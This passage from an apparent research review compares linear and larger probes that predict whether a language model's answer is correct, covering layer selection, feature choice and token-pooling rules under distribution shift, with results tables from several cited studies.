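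In *Can Linear Probes Measure LLM Uncertainty?*, Dakhmouche, Letellier and Gorji (2025) use the relationship between neighbouring layers to estimate uncertainty. They suspected that a model's internal computation follows a different pattern when the model answers incorrectly. Their method, the Bayesian Linear Lens, describes that pattern with many small regressions.

A separate linear regression for each number in a layer's hidden state predicts how much the layer will change that number, given the previous layer's state. One set of regressions is trained on questions the model answered correctly and another on questions it answered incorrectly. The regressions are Bayesian, which here means they start from the assumption that the weights are small and predict a probability distribution for the change instead of a single value.

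For a new answer, the method compares the actual change with both predictions:

log ratio = ln [P(change | previous layer, correct) ÷ P(change | previous layer, incorrect)]

For example, suppose the regression for correct answers predicts a change of 0.2 and the one for incorrect answers predicts 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the actual change is 0.25, the log ratio is 3.0, so the change is about 20 times as probable under the regression for correct answers.

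A model with 32 layers yields more than 100,000 of these ratios. Dakhmouche and colleagues kept the 100 that best separated correct from incorrect answers and combined them in a logistic regression whose penalty sets many weights to zero. They fitted the layer-to-layer regressions on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions and tested the method on about 14,000 others from MMLU.

The table gives the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability alone, then combined with each of three kinds of input. All three use the hidden states for the answer token. "Separate distributions" is a simpler version of the method. It fits a normal distribution to each change and ignores the previous layer.

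| Model | Probability alone | With raw hidden states | With separate distributions | With layer-to-layer regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.809 | 0.811 | 0.812 | 0.812 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.650 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.791 | 0.795 | 0.796 | 0.795 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.743 | 0.769 | 0.773 | 0.770 |

The regressions improve on the raw hidden states by less than 0.001 in every model, which is smaller than the variation between test folds. Predicting one layer from the previous one therefore doesn't seem to make information about correctness any easier to find. Dakhmouche and colleagues also report AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90 on TriviaQA, but they used a sparse probe on the model's activations for that test instead of the regressions.

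The simplest way to use every layer is to concatenate all the hidden states and train the probe to pick out the useful parts. The input is then very large, which makes overfitting more likely, and much of it is redundant because neighbouring layers' states differ by only one update.

The raw-hidden-state baseline is similar to this approach because it selects its 100 numbers from all the layers. Without the softmax probability as an input, it did clearly better than that probability alone on Qwen3-8B (0.827 to 0.650) and modestly better on SmolLM3-3B, but slightly worse on Llama and Ministral. Access to every layer therefore doesn't reliably beat the softmax probability, which requires no training. Neither Dakhmouche and colleagues nor Xiao and colleagues compare their methods with a trained probe on one middle layer, or test them on a dataset that differs from the training data.

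### How choosing the best layer inflates a score

If a researcher tests a probe on many layers and reports the highest score, that score tends to be too high. Suppose eight layers all have a true AUROC of 0.80, and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the errors are independent, the highest of the eight scores will average about 0.814. In practice, the layers are tested on the same answers, so their errors are correlated and this inflation is usually smaller.

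The solution is to choose the layer on one set of answers and measure its performance on another. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, did this in a different probing task and measured how much it mattered. They trained linear probes to recover properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the hidden states of 16 models, testing 12 layers in each.

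They divided the examples into three groups, A, B and C, with no word in more than one group. They trained a probe on each pair of groups and tested it on the third. To choose a layer for group A, they took the one with the best average accuracy on B and C, and recorded its accuracy on A. They did the same for B and C, then averaged the three results. Taking the highest accuracy over all layers instead would have inflated the score by 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

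That is a small effect, but Acharya and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure doesn't separate the groups completely. The probe they tested on group B was trained on A and C, so group A still had some influence on the layer chosen for it. A fully nested procedure would set A aside, divide the remaining examples again, and use only those to choose the layer. Dakhmouche and colleagues use this kind of nesting to tune the penalty in their logistic regression.

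The inflation could be much larger for uncertainty probes under shift, where results vary more from run to run. On SciQ at far shift, the middle layer's PRR had a standard deviation of 0.10 over five runs. If eight equally good layers each varied this much, independently of one another, the best single run would exceed the true PRR by about 0.14 on average. Fixing the layer in advance avoids this bias, but the middle layer, a natural default, would have been a poor choice for Qwen-2.5-3B.

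### Choosing a layer for unfamiliar data

Choosing a layer on held-out examples gives a reliable score only for data like those examples. Two layers can score equally well on such data even if only one of them gives the probe a signal that also works on other kinds of data.

Acharya and colleagues found an example of different signals at different depths. When they asked models for a word's last letter, the probe's accuracy peaked about a tenth of the way through the layers and rose again in the second half. The early peak was similar in models of every size and may just reflect the word's spelling passing to the next token. The later rise was stronger in larger models. Selecting a layer by accuracy alone can lead to either depth, and in small models it sometimes led to one of the first few layers.

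In ProbeDrift, in-distribution scores were a fairly good guide to which layer would do best at far shift. For four of the six models, the layer with the highest in-distribution PRR also had the highest PRR at far shift. This held even for Qwen, whose best layer was eight after the middle. For the other two, Gemma and Falcon, the chosen layer's far-shift PRR was within 0.1 of the highest. But these in-distribution scores are averages over three datasets, and someone building a probe may have only one.

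When the layer is chosen using a single dataset, the choice can come down to noise. In the single runs on SciQ, the middle layer led the last by 0.02 in-distribution, less than the standard deviation of 0.03 for either layer, so another run could easily have put the last layer ahead. Over five runs at far shift, the middle layer averaged 0.29 and the last −0.02. Choosing the last layer because it looks nearly as good on familiar questions could therefore remove all of the probe's value on unfamiliar ones.

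Someone with several labelled datasets can run a more relevant test by leaving out one dataset at a time, training on the rest and choosing the layer that does best on the omitted data. In ProbeDrift, the best layer at near shift was also the best at far shift in five of the six models, counting one tie. That is one more model than with in-distribution selection, which is too small a difference to show that leaving out datasets is worth the extra work. But this method measures transfer directly, which a random split of one dataset can't do.

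## Which feature to extract

For unfamiliar data, Srey et al. recommend small structured features, while Stacey et al. recommend the raw hidden state from the middle layer. They disagree even though each study kept the rest of its probe's design the same when comparing features.

### Nineteen features under the same conditions

Srey and colleagues tested 19 features on five language models with between 4 and 12 billion parameters: three versions of Qwen, one of Llama and one of Gemma. They used seven datasets, which they group into three tasks:

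- **Short answers:** TriviaQA, SciQ and PopQA, which asks about little-known people and things.
- **Yes or no:** BoolQ, where the prompt includes a passage to read, and StrategyQA, where the answer takes several steps of reasoning.
- **Multiple choice:** ARC, which has science questions, and CommonsenseQA.

Each dataset provides about 800 answers for training and 200 for testing. The researchers trained a separate linear probe for every combination of model, dataset and feature, which makes 665 probes for the comparison on familiar data. They trained each probe five times.

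Eight of the features come from hidden states. Three are raw: the last layer's state for the last token, the average state over all tokens and layers, and the concatenation of each layer's average over tokens. The other five are summaries such as SATMD's distances. Five more features come from token probabilities, two come from attention, and four combine different kinds of signal. One of the combinations, Internal Variance, consists of SIVR's circular variance, generalised variance and entropy for the whole answer.

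The table gives the average AUROC of twelve of the features. The first column covers all five models. The other two cover only Qwen-3-8B, with one training run per probe, so they aren't directly comparable with the first. "Same task" is the average over the ten pairs of training and test datasets that share a task, such as TriviaQA and SciQ. "New task" is the average over the other 32 pairs, such as TriviaQA and BoolQ.

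| Feature | Familiar data | New dataset, same task | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state, average of all layers and tokens | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Attention to two preceding tokens, plus top probability | 0.820 | 0.778 | 0.567 |
| Hidden state, last layer and last token | 0.819 | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Attention to two preceding tokens | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
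| Hidden states from every layer, side by side | 0.809 | 0.760 | 0.611 |
| Ten highest probabilities at each layer | 0.765 | 0.676 | 0.554 |
| Internal Variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |
| Ten highest probabilities at the output | 0.753 | 0.639 | 0.588 |
| SATMD | 0.648 | 0.561 | 0.458 |
| Entropy | 0.583 | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| Generalised variance | 0.529 | 0.717 | 0.661 |

### Raw signals win on familiar data

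On familiar data, raw hidden states and attention features take the top six places. The top four scores are within 0.01 of each other, and their average ranks are 3.7 to 4.4 with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5, so their order means little. Lookback ratios match the best hidden state with fewer dimensions, for example 1,024 instead of 4,096 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The features rank differently on calibration. Internal Variance has the lowest expected calibration error, at 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the average hidden state. These figures are probably all somewhat too high. A test set of 200 answers puts only about 20 in each of the ten bins, so even a perfectly calibrated probe would show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance.

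SATMD's ECE of 0.62 is high enough to suggest a problem with how the probe was fitted. About 65 per cent of the answers were correct, judging from the precision-recall scores of features that perform at chance, so a probe that classified nearly every test answer as wrong would have an ECE of about 0.65. This could happen if Srey and colleagues left out the step in which SATMD splits the training answers, because new answers would then lie much further from the centre than the ones used to fit the probe. They say they follow the original methods, but their formula for SATMD doesn't include the split.

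Liang and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect raw signals to do well. They rank the model's signals in a chain that starts with the layers' updates, followed by the hidden state, the next-token probabilities and the probabilities of different meanings. Each step along the chain can lose information but can't add any.

Liang and colleagues illustrate the chain with two questions to a small Qwen model. On a mathematics question, the model's sampled answers give the same wrong result, so the spread of meanings is low, but the hidden state lies close to a direction associated with uncertainty. On an opinion question, the token probabilities are spread over many phrasings, but the answers all take the same side. The hidden state is more useful for the first question, and the meanings for the second. Liang and colleagues also examine the order of the chain empirically, by predicting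 correctness.

The ranking on familiar data broadly fits the chain. Hidden states score about 0.82, the ten highest output probabilities 0.75, and entropy, a single number computed from the probabilities, 0.58. Much of the loss probably comes from keeping only ten probabilities or reducing the full list to one number. The full list can retain nearly everything in the final hidden state, because the output matrix turns that state's 4,096 numbers into more than 100,000.

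A probe trained on only 800 answers may not be able to use extra information. Concatenating the hidden states from every layer keeps at least as much information as averaging them, but scores 0.02 lower on familiar data and 0.03 to 0.04 lower on new datasets. Adding a different kind of signal worked better. Including the average top probability, a single number, raised the attention feature's score by 0.01 on familiar data and 0.04 on new tasks.

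### Which features transfer

The ranking of features changes little on a new dataset from the same task. Lookback ratios and raw hidden states still lead, and Internal Variance is behind both. The ranking changes much more on a new task, where Internal Variance scores 0.746 and no other feature exceeds 0.67.

Only some structured features support Srey and colleagues' conclusion that such features are more robust. On new tasks, the average hidden state has a higher AUROC than SATMD, the lookback ratios and both features made from the ten highest probabilities. Only Internal Variance and generalised variance, which is one of Internal Variance's three components, beat it.

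Lookback ratios fall the most, from first place on the same task to near chance on a new one. A likely reason is that the ratio depends on the length of the prompt as well as the answer. If a head places 0.8 of its attention on the prompt and 0.2 on four new tokens, the ratio is 0.24 with a 50-token prompt but only 0.07 with a 200-token prompt, and a prompt containing a BoolQ passage could easily be that long. Datasets within a task tend to have more similar prompts, so the problem would be smaller between them.

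Results for single-number features are easy to misread because a linear probe on one number can learn only whether high values go with correct or incorrect answers, plus a cut-off that doesn't affect AUROC. If it learns the wrong direction, an AUROC of 0.65 becomes 0.35. Entropy's score of 0.389 on the same task suggests that this happened often, since reversing every probe would have given 0.611. Generalised variance, by contrast, scores higher on new data, but Srey and colleagues don't regard this as a real improvement. They found that probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same test answers in nearly opposite orders, so a probe from another dataset may happen to have learned the direction that suits the test data.

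Internal Variance consists of three numbers and is less prone to this problem, but its lead on new tasks was measured on one model in one run. When the researchers repeated the transfer tests with Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost most of their advantage, but the ranking of individual features changed substantially. They conclude that no feature is best for every model.

### Claims in longer text

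Srey and colleagues also tested whether probes trained on the seven datasets could find errors in longer texts. They asked three models to write about 500 subjects, including people, books, cities, inventions and films. Another language model split the texts into single claims, and a different one labelled about 540 to 980 claims per domain as true or false. The labelling model had reference material for the first set of biographies but relied on its own knowledge for the other eight domains.

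The probes in the first group were trained on about 7,000 short answers pooled from the seven datasets, and those in the second on only 256 labelled claims, all from the first set of biographies. The third group needs no training. The table shows the average AUROC over the other eight domains, with standard errors of about 0.01.

| Training data | Feature | Qwen-3-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
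|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | Last hidden state | 0.577 | 0.587 | 0.551 |
| Short answers | Lookback ratios | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Short answers | Ten highest probabilities at each layer | 0.687 | 0.606 | 0.609 |
| Short answers | Internal Variance | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Biography claims | Last hidden state | 0.620 | 0.594 | 0.562 |
| Biography claims | Internal Variance | 0.641 | 0.584 | 0.661 |
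| None | Entropy | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
| None | Energy | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |
| None | Semantic entropy | 0.668 | 0.626 | 0.634 |

Energy is a score computed from the model's output before softmax turns it into probabilities. Semantic entropy here uses five sampled answers per question.

The structured features transferred better than the last hidden state, by up to 0.11, but none of them clearly beat the best untrained score. Internal Variance combines average entropy with two measures of spread across layers, using a probe trained on 7,000 labelled answers. In this test, it was never better than average entropy alone. The two were within 0.002 of each other with Qwen and Llama, and entropy was 0.015 better with Gemma.

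The last hidden state has the opposite strengths. A probe trained on 256 of Qwen's biography claims had an AUROC of 0.78 on claims from the same set of biographies, better than any other method in the comparison, but only 0.65 on a second set, about other people. On the eight new domains, it still did better than the same kind of probe trained on about 27 times as many short answers, so for this feature, the kind of training text mattered more than the number of labels.

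Among the probes trained on short answers, an average of three was the most consistent choice. The three used lookback ratios, the ten highest probabilities at each layer, and Internal Variance, and their average scored 0.673, 0.615 and 0.660 on the three models. Results for individual domains are less reliable. For example, only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were false, and the standard errors there are around 0.05.

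Srey and colleagues also took features from a different model than the one that wrote the text. They ran Gemma's finished text through the much smaller Qwen-3-4B and applied an Internal Variance probe trained on Qwen-3-4B's own short answers. The AUROC was 0.629, compared with 0.591 using Gemma's own signals. As with Liu and colleagues' result on trivia, a probe doesn't seem to need the signals of the model that wrote the answer, so it can be used on text from a model whose internal signals aren't public. The choice of the second model matters, though. When Gemma processed Qwen-3-8B's text, lookback ratios had an AUROC of 0.44, which is worse than guessing.

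### ProbeDrift's comparison of features

Stacey and colleagues compared features on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, using SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The middle-layer hidden state, averaged over the answer's tokens, had a PRR of 0.58 in-distribution, 0.32 at near shift and 0.28 at far shift, with negative scores counted as zero. It did better than the attention features at far shift. Lookback ratios and token probabilities were less effective on their own.

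UHead's results also favor hidden states under shift. In the main comparison, where UHead reads attention weights and token probabilities, its version with one transformer layer had an average far-shift PRR of 0.03 over the two models. With the middle-layer hidden state as input instead, the same transformer reached 0.21. The comparison isn't exact, because the first figure covers three short-answer datasets and the second replaces one of them with PubMedQA. That change should have made the second test harder, since nearly every probe fails on PubMedQA's long answers under shift.

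Probes trained on token probabilities gave weak results, yet MSP, which is also computed from token probabilities, beats every pure probe on unfamiliar short answers. This could be because MSP has a fixed formula, in which higher probabilities always mean more confidence. A trained probe has to learn how much weight to give each probability, and those weights may suit only the training data. The entropy probes that learned the wrong direction in Srey and colleagues' study are a simple example.

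### Linear and larger probes

A feature can also look weak because the probe is unsuitable. Stacey and colleagues tested this by training different probes on the same middle-layer hidden state. The table gives the average PRR over the same two models and three datasets, without setting negative scores to zero.

| Probe | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
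| SAPLMA with an extra stage of 512 numbers | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| SAPLMA with only its 64-number stage | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| UHead's transformer, one layer | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| UHead's transformer, two layers | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Linear, gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Linear, exact solution | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Linear, exact solution with ridge penalty | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
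| Linear, exact solution after PCA | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Changing SAPLMA's size has almost no effect. A linear probe scores 0.06 lower than SAPLMA in-distribution but matches it at far shift. How the linear probe is fitted matters far more than the size of the network. Gradient descent gives a far-shift PRR of 0.26, while solving for the weights exactly gives 0.05.

The exact solution minimises the squared error on the training answers. With 4,096 weights and 1,800 answers, a linear probe can reduce that error to zero by also fitting the noise and labelling mistakes in the training data. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest patterns first, so stopping it early means the probe fits less of the noise. The other rows fit this explanation, since a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights, recovers some of the lost performance, and PCA, which reduces the number of inputs, recovers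 more.

This may have put lookback ratios at a disadvantage in ProbeDrift's main comparison. Chuang and colleagues used logistic regression, which needs yes/no labels. Stacey and colleagues replaced it with ordinary linear regression so that they could train on graded scores. For an exact least-squares fit with n training answers and p inputs, a textbook result gives the extra error on new answers that comes from estimating the weights:

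extra error = noise variance × p ÷ (n − p − 1)

The formula assumes normally distributed inputs and a truly linear relationship. With 1,800 answers and Llama's 1,024 lookback ratios, the extra error is about 1.3 times the noise variance, so it exceeds the error that even a perfect linear probe would make. This extra error could help explain why lookback ratios had an in-distribution PRR of only 0.27 in ProbeDrift, compared with 0.63 for SAPLMA, even though they matched the best hidden states in the factorised study. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because lookback ratios were also weak in the separate comparison of features.

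Srey and colleagues fitted all their linear probes by gradient descent and stopped when the validation AUROC no longer improved. Their two larger probes, a network with one hidden layer of 32 units and a convolutional network that slides small filters along the list of inputs, generally did worse than the linear probe on new datasets. In the test on longer texts, for example, they trained probes on the last hidden state of Qwen-3-8B with 128 labelled biography claims. The network with one hidden layer had an AUROC of 0.737 on biographies, slightly above the linear probe's 0.724, but 0.572 on the other eight domains, where the linear probe scored 0.608.

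Neither study supports using a large probe on unfamiliar data. They differ on whether a larger probe does harm, possibly because they used different amounts of training data. A network is more likely to learn accidental patterns from 128 claims than from 1,800 answers. Larger probes do help weak inputs on familiar data, perhaps because they can express relationships that a linear probe can't, such as when both very high and very low values of a single number indicate an error.

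### Why the two studies recommend different features

The two studies largely agree where they tested similar features. In Srey and colleagues' study, the average hidden state beats attention weights, lookback ratios and SATMD on new tasks. In ProbeDrift, the middle-layer hidden state beats the same three kinds of feature at far shift. The conflict comes from features that only one team tested.

Srey and colleagues took raw hidden states from the last layer, from an average of all layers or from all layers concatenated, but never from a middle layer alone. The last layer was a poor choice under shift in ProbeDrift, and an average of all layers mixes the middle ones with early and late ones that transfer less well. Stacey and colleagues didn't test Internal Variance or either of its measures of spread across layers, which were among the best features on new tasks in Srey and colleagues' study.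 Each team may therefore have found the most robust feature among those it tested.

This explanation is an inference from the two designs, and neither team has tested it. It fits one result, in which the average of all layers beat the last layer by 0.04 on new tasks, as expected if the middle layers carry the signal that transfers best. But that average also covers all the tokens, while the last-layer state comes from one token, so either difference could explain the gain.

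The kind of shift could also be responsible. Srey and colleagues prompted for concise answers in every task, so a probe moved to a new task was still applied to short outputs. In ProbeDrift, a probe at far shift might be trained on summaries and then tested on two-word answers. Entropy could be a poor guide on the summaries, as MSP was, and a probe trained there might learn to ignore it. SATMD-MSP seems to have failed in this way. Internal Variance relies partly on entropy, so in ProbeDrift it might lose the advantage it had in the factorised study.

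An experiment could separate these explanations by running the same features through both sets of transfer tests. It would need at least:

- the middle-layer hidden state averaged over tokens, along with the states from four and eight layers later, because ProbeDrift's one exception to the middle layer was a Qwen model and the factorised study's transfer ranking also comes from a Qwen model;
- the average of all layers, to connect the results with those of Srey and colleagues;
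- Internal Variance with and without entropy;
- entropy alone with its direction fixed in advance, so that higher entropy always means less confidence.

A comparison of features would have to use the same language models, correctness labels and number of training answers for each feature. Each probe should be linear and trained by gradient descent at least five times from different starting weights, since a single result on data far from the training distribution can change considerably with those weights.

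If the missing middle layer explains the conflict, that layer should come close to Internal Variance on the factorised study's new tasks, which would put it about 0.11 AUROC above the average of all layers. If Internal Variance scores higher in both sets of tests, Srey and colleagues' preference for structured features would be right, at least for this feature, and ProbeDrift's ranking would reflect what it left out. If each feature scores higher only in the tests where it has already done well, the choice of feature would depend on how the new data differ from the training data, and a single ranking for "unfamiliar data" would be misleading.

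## Which tokens to read and how to pool them

A probe needs one input or one score for the whole answer, but the model computes hidden states, attention weights and probabilities for each token. In most of the comparisons of layers and features, researchers averaged these signals over the answer's tokens. The choice of pooling rule determines how much a single wrong word affects the result.

The main options, and the reason for each, are:

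- **Last prompt token.** Its hidden state is available before the model writes anything, so a system could decide not to answer at all. It reflects the answer only as far as the model has already settled on one.
- **Last answer token.** Attention can carry information to it from every earlier token, so it may act as a summary. Semantic entropy probes read both this token and the last prompt token.
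- **Mean over the answer.** Every token counts equally, and some of the random variation between tokens cancels out.
- **Tokens that state the answer.** In "The capital is Canberra", only *Canberra* answers the question, and the other tokens may just add noise.
- **Maximum over tokens.** The probe scores every token, and the answer receives the highest uncertainty score. Correct text elsewhere in the answer can't hide an error.
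- **Learned weights.** Training determines how much each token counts.

### One wrong token among twenty

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and the model answers, "Canberra is the capital city of Australia, and it lies inland, about 250 kilometres north of Sydney." If every word, number and punctuation mark is one token, the answer has 20 tokens. Canberra is south-west of Sydney, so token 17, *north*, is wrong.

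Suppose a probe gives *north* an uncertainty of 0.90 and the other words 0.05 each. It gives the final full stop 0.20, because attention has carried some evidence of the error there. The mean is

(0.90 + 0.20 + 18 × 0.05) ÷ 20 = 0.10

Now suppose the model writes *southwest* instead, which makes the whole answer correct, but the probe wrongly gives *inland* 0.60 and everything else 0.05. The table compares the two answers.

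| Rule | Answer with an error | Correct answer with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Last answer token | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Maximum | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Learned weights | 0.49 | 0.33 |

For the last row, the probe computes a relevance score for each token, r = q · h, where h is the token's hidden state and q is a vector learned in training. Softmax turns these scores into weights. The example assumes a score of 3 for *north* in one answer and *inland* in the other, and 0 for every other token. *North* or *inland* then gets 51 per cent of the weight in its answer.

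The mean barely separates the two answers, and it does worse on longer text. With 180 more correct tokens, the first answer's mean would fall to 0.055. The maximum would still be 0.90, but a longer answer has more tokens that could trigger a false alarm. If each correct token independently had a 1 per cent chance of scoring above 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 on the maximum would flag 18 per cent of correct 20-token answers and 87 per cent of correct 200-token answers.

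The best rule also depends on what counts as a correct answer. If the label covers only the capital, which is all the user asked for, it is appropriate to read just *Canberra*, and the probe would return 0.05. If a single false statement makes the whole answer incorrect, the maximum is a more natural choice. If the label grades how much of the text is right, the mean is suitable.

### ProbeDrift's comparison of six rules

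Stacey and colleagues compared six pooling rules using SAPLMA on the middle layer. The table shows the average PRR for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B over SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The random token, drawn from the answer, is a baseline.

| Rule | In-distribution | Near shift | Far shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last answer token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
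| Mean over prompt and answer | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Mean over the prompt | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Last prompt token | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The mean over the answer and the last answer token are almost equal until far shift, where the last token loses most of its value. Stacey and colleagues repeated this comparison on six models:

| Model | Near shift, mean | Near shift, last | Far shift, mean | Far shift, last |
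|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | −0.09 |
| Average | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

At far shift, the mean does better in every model, though by only 0.01 in Falcon. The average gap is 0.12, about twice the 0.06 that differences in starting weights could plausibly produce in a six-model average.

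The last token may transfer poorly because it plays a different role in each task. A summary usually ends with a full stop, while a short trivia answer may end with part of a name, so a probe trained on summaries would read an unfamiliar kind of token when applied to trivia. The random token's results fit this explanation. It contains less information than the last token in-distribution, but it keeps about half of its PRR at far shift, while the last token keeps about a sixth. Stacey and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

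Including the prompt generally makes a probe worse. With short answers, an average over all tokens consists mostly of the prompt. If the prompt has 50 tokens and the answer has three, the answer gets less than 6 per cent of the weight.

A probe on the last prompt token achieves a surprisingly high in-distribution PRR of 0.46, about 80 per cent of the score from averaging over the answer. It can learn which questions a model tends to get wrong, but it would give the same score to two different answers to the same question. Probes that read the answer may also rely on the question's difficulty, since attention carries information from the prompt into the answer's hidden states.

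The ranking of the rules also depends partly on how the researchers measure correctness. The next table gives the far-shift PRR for Llama-3.1-8B under four correctness measures, the last being a GPT-5 score.

| Rule | AlignScore | ROUGE-L | Exact match | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the answer | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Last answer token | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Random answer token | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
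| Mean over prompt and answer | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean over the prompt | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Last prompt token | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With GPT-5's scores, the mean over all tokens beats the mean over the answer by 0.01, too little to matter. A more important exception is that all three rules that use the prompt beat the last answer token. The last prompt token also beats a random answer token in some other settings, such as near shift with GPT-5's scores (0.43 to 0.35). The mean over the answer is still the safest of the six rules, because it is first or within 0.03 of first for every measure and setting.

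However, this evidence comes almost entirely from very short answers. On PubMedQA, where answers average 37 words, all six rules had a PRR between −0.12 and 0.01 under both kinds of shift when averaged over Llama and Gemma. The differences at far shift therefore come from SciQ and TriviaQA, whose answers average 1.5 and 2.3 words. Averaging can't dilute an error much over so few tokens. The comparison also leaves out the maximum.

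### Tokens that state the answer

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes on the exact-answer tokens, the part of the text that directly answers the question. This way, the probe doesn't depend on which token comes last. For example, "The capital is Canberra." and "Canberra, which is an inland city" end differently, but the exact answer in both is *Canberra*.

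To find these tokens, a program has to locate whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong. If it searched for the reference answer instead, it would find a match mainly when the model was right, so whether it found a match would reveal the label. One way to locate the model's answer is to have a language model copy out the short answer and then search the text for those words.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared the exact-answer rule with three others. They trained probes on answers from Fanar1-9b (an Arabic-centric model), Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma3-12B. The questions came from TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, which cover general knowledge, and from a mathematics dataset. The table shows the average AUROC over the three datasets.

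| Rule | Fanar | Qwen | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-answer tokens | 0.774 | 0.722 | 0.766 | 0.754 |
| Last answer token | 0.745 | 0.770 | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| One token chosen by uncertainty | 0.751 | 0.720 | 0.702 | 0.724 |
| Mean over selected tokens | 0.777 | 0.749 | 0.779 | 0.768 |

Exact-answer tokens beat the last token on all three datasets for Fanar but on none for the other two models. This suggests that the benefit depends on the model, but because this is a reimplementation, it doesn't show that Orgad and colleagues' own results were wrong. Extraction errors may also matter, because they make the probe read the wrong tokens.

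Probes that read only the exact-answer tokens still transfer poorly. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on others, some from the same task and some from different tasks. According to Stacey and colleagues' summary, the probes rarely beat untrained baselines on unfamiliar data. ProbeDrift didn't test exact-answer tokens separately, but they make up nearly all of a two-word answer, so its mean over the tokens of short answers is a close substitute. That mean also falls behind MSP under distribution shift.

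### Letting uncertainty choose the tokens

The mean over selected tokens in the last table comes from Zhou and colleagues' own method, which uses the model's uncertainty about each token to decide which hidden states to average. It needs no extraction step. For each token, they take the K highest scores that the model produced before softmax, a₁ to a_K, and compute

epistemic uncertainty = K ÷ [(a₁ + 1) + … + (a_K + 1)]

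Higher scores count as more evidence, so they lower the uncertainty. The paper's opening example shows that this number can't establish on its own whether an answer is reliable. When Zhou and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was, it answered Joe Biden, which was out of date. The five scores they list for the answer's first token give an uncertainty of 0.045. After they added a false statement that Oliver Trump had won the 2024 election, the model gave that name instead, and the uncertainty fell to 0.033.

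They found the same pattern on a larger scale. They took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, had another model rewrite the supporting passages to contain plausible errors, and sampled 15 answers to each question. The models answered some questions mostly correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with a false one. On those questions, the models were generally more certain of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

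The probe therefore uses uncertainty only to select tokens, and predicts correctness from their hidden states. On TriviaQA, Zhou and colleagues tried 15 ways of selecting tokens in each of the last 20 layers. Averaging several tokens worked better than using a single token. According to the caption of their results, the best rule combined the last token with the five least uncertain tokens. This conflicts with their conclusion that highly uncertain tokens are especially useful.

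The paper also describes the averaged probes as the best overall, but they tie with the last token at 0.768 over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Choosing among 300 combinations of rule and layer also tends to favour scores that are high by chance. If an answer has five tokens or fewer, the best rule covers all of them and is almost the same as an ordinary mean. The results support averaging several tokens, but they don't establish that uncertainty is a good way to choose them.

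### Learning the weights

Learned weights could in principle let the probe pick out a wrong token wherever it occurs, but the probe then has to learn those weights from the same labels as everything else. A probe trained on trivia answers, for example, may learn to give most of the weight to names and so miss a wrong compass direction such as *north*.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2024) used learned pooling and combined signals from all layers. Stacey and colleagues cite it as evidence of limited robustness because the combined probes did not always transfer well.

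UHead's transformer also learns how to combine tokens. Given the same hidden states in ProbeDrift, its one-layer version did slightly worse at far shift than SAPLMA, which used a simple average of them. The two probes differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learned pooling, but it gives no sign of an advantage.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also explored new pooling rules in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect whether a conversation is high-stakes, not whether an answer is correct. Their method was among those that beat the baselines on unfamiliar data in Stacey and colleagues' survey, but the ranking of pooling rules may not carry over to correctness. In a conversation about a medical emergency, for example, many words from both the user and the model could indicate the stakes, whereas a factual error may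 lie in a single word of the answer.

### Entities and claims in longer text

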